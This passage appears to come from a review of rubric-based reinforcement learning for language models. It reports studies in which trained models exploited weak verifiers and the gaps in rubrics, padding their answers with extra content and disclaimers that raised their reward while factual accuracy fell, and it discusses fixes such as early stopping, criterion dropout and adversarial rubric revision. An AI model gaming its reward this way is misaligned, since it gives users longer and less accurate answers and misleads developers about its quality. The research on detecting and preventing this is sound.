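The experts then tested each criterion on the verifier. They graded an answer by hand, checked that the verifier agreed, edited the answer to deserve the opposite verdict, and checked again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the verifier flagged the words "his heart". The expert who wrote the criterion had to explain that alliteration meant repeating stressed consonants for poetic effect. As with ripple-down rules, seeing a mistake prompted the expert to supply knowledge they had left out.

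### A verifier that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues, who also work for Scale AI, studied what goes wrong when training runs longer. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with two different verifiers, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading AI models, not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

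Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted as met, by weight, were rejected by all three panel members. For example, if the newly accepted criteria were worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejected 39 points' worth, the share would be 39%.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
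| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Most of the new credit that the weak verifier gave late in training was therefore false. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%, while its training reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.6%. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

The two verifiers had looked similar before a model was trained against them. On a separate set of ordinary answers that medical experts had labeled, the weak verifier scored 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2. The gap became large during training.

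The verifiers' mistakes were similar in kind:

- In 36% of cases, a criterion required several things and the verifier accepted an answer that had only some of them.
- In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer only implied or didn't explain.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

Rubric writers can reduce some of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria and stating the required fact in the criterion, as Surge's experts did. But the strong verifier, though it made fewer mistakes, made the same kinds in about the same proportions.

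### A rubric that leaves out faults

Better verification solved only part of the problem. After the model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, the panel of three AI models compared its new answers with its earlier ones. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench. These are the judges' average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7:

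| Quality | Medical training topics, before and after | HealthBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The trained model wrote answers almost three times as long, which covered more of what the rubrics required but also contained more false claims. The rubrics did little to discourage this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Rubric writers can list the facts that a good answer needs more easily than the errors a bad one might contain, which they can't list in full.

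The size of the decline is uncertain because no physicians compared the answers. When judging without the rubrics, the AI judges also had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Those instructions are reasonable, but they are still written criteria, and they penalize what the trained model had learned to do.

AI models wrote the rubrics in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't directly show that experts' rubrics have the same weakness. The HealthBench results suggest that they do, to a lesser degree. The physicians who wrote its rubrics gave 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults. On the HealthBench questions where each set of judges had a clear favorite, judges with those rubrics preferred the trained model 68% of the time, and judges without them preferred the original 57% of the time. But the model hadn't trained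 on the physicians' rubrics, and HealthBench's questions are different, so better rubrics may not be the reason for the smaller gap.

### What the model learned from the rubrics

Another measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that little of a rubric carries over to new questions. When the untrained model could read the rubric for a medical question before answering, the panel gave it an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. After training with the weak verifier, the model never got above 0.38 without the rubric.

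Much of a rubric applies only to the question it was written for. About half the weight in these rubrics was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Learning to include that fact doesn't help a model calculate a dose of bicarbonate. Habits that suit many questions, such as adding disclaimers, are easier to learn. During training, the share of disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 26% to 60%, while the share of specific-statement criteria it met rose only from 21% to 34%.

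The main limit on how rubrics carry expert judgment may be that a physician's rubric records only what matters in one case. The model has to infer from thousands of rubrics how a physician decides what matters, and it can earn points much more easily by adding a disclaimer to every answer.

### Repairing rubrics

One repair is to stop training before the model gets worse. Reward from the training verifier is no guide to when that happens, and repeatedly consulting a panel of stronger models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

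Δ = average of [log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question, rubric)],

calculated per token, or piece of text. As Δ approaches zero, the model answers more as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on some steps. All answers to a question in the same step face the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The researchers, most of them also at Scale AI, used a stronger judge to check the results on other benchmarks:

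| Score with an 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, no dropout | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Late in training, no dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Late in training, about half the criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout, if the developers had known when to stop. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers made the medical score late in training worse, at 27.0%.

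Dropout works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If three such criteria are each dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and this improved the results further. But no form of dropout can penalize a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover.

Adversarial revision can add the missing criteria. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have an AI model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, an answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a separate AI judge confirms that the fault is serious, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

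When one answer in a pair was known to be better, the revised rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the AI model's first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when an AI model described possible faults without writing a bad answer. Models trained with the revised rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

No experts took part in this process, but an expert might be a better judge of which faults are serious.

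Developers can also add penalties for faults they already know about. A method called RIFL attaches the same list of penalties to every rubric. According to Mehta and colleagues, RIFL improved a model's AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points. But it also used a specially trained verifier that agreed with people much better than an ordinary one (0.728 against 0.515), so the total gain doesn't show how much the penalties helped. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the AI-written penalties from their rubrics, the score didn't change. They suggest that predicting a model's worst mistakes may require human expertise.

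### Turning interviews into standards

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to record how experts reason as well as what they conclude, and its first use, on AI answers about the news. The authors work for Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems using experts' standards, so they were testing their own company's product.

1. Interviewers show senior experts real AI answers and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. The company has done several hundred hours of interviews across different fields.
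2. Staff look for steps that the experts have in common and write them up as standards.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently. If they often disagree about one of them, the staff rewrite it.
4. Engineers adjust an AI judge until its verdicts match the experts' final labels as closely as possible. They can't change the standards at this stage.

The standard for neutrality became a flowchart. It starts with the kind of request, because a one-sided answer is a fault when someone asks an open question, but not when they ask for a speech supporting that side. A flat list of criteria could easily miss this distinction.

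| Question about an answer or its sources | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge against final labels (F-measure) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is it? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the source? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does it lean politically? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The company's target was 0.67, which the experts narrowly missed on political lean. These experts hadn't written the standards, so the results are good evidence that specialists can convey fairly subtle distinctions through written standards.

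The company also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of rating sources. The judge that used the experts' standards agreed with experts on which sources were bad far more than either agent's method did. Its kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' methods. But the judge had also been adjusted to match experts' labels, which the agents never saw, so the comparison doesn't show whether the written standards or the labeled examples made the difference.

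Agreement was much weaker on the sourcing of whole answers. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts', though this was still more than twice the figure for either agent. Forum AI used the standards to evaluate models, not to train them, so it is also unknown how well the standards would work on a model trained to score well on them.

### General principles

Some developers write a list of principles that apply to every question. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such a list, often called a constitution, as the general form of a rubric. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model uses such principles to criticize answers or choose between them, and these criticisms and choices become the training signal.

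Shan and Shao express the relationship between a constitution and a rubric in terms of probability. The constitution gives a range of criteria that might matter, and the question narrows that range. A rubric is one of several that a reasonable author could have written, and a model that exploits its wording has overfit to that one version. Averaging over several rubrics should help. If an answer full of padding scores 0.9 on one physician's rubric and 0.5 on two others, its average is 0.63. But averaging doesn't help if all three physicians forgot to penalize padding.

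Principles take experts fewer hours to write than thousands of separate rubrics, but they leave more for the AI judge to decide. Gunjal and colleagues used one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, for every question. It worked less well than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required. General criteria can also be easy to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a model can satisfy "well-organized" by opening each answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains.

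Like MYCIN's rules, these criteria came without reasons. A principle that explains why conciseness matters might help a judge recognize when a long answer is justified. But in ordinary rubric training, only the judge would see the explanation. The model being trained gets a number, and a reward of 0.57 doesn't indicate whether the model left out a minor detail or recommended five times the right dose.
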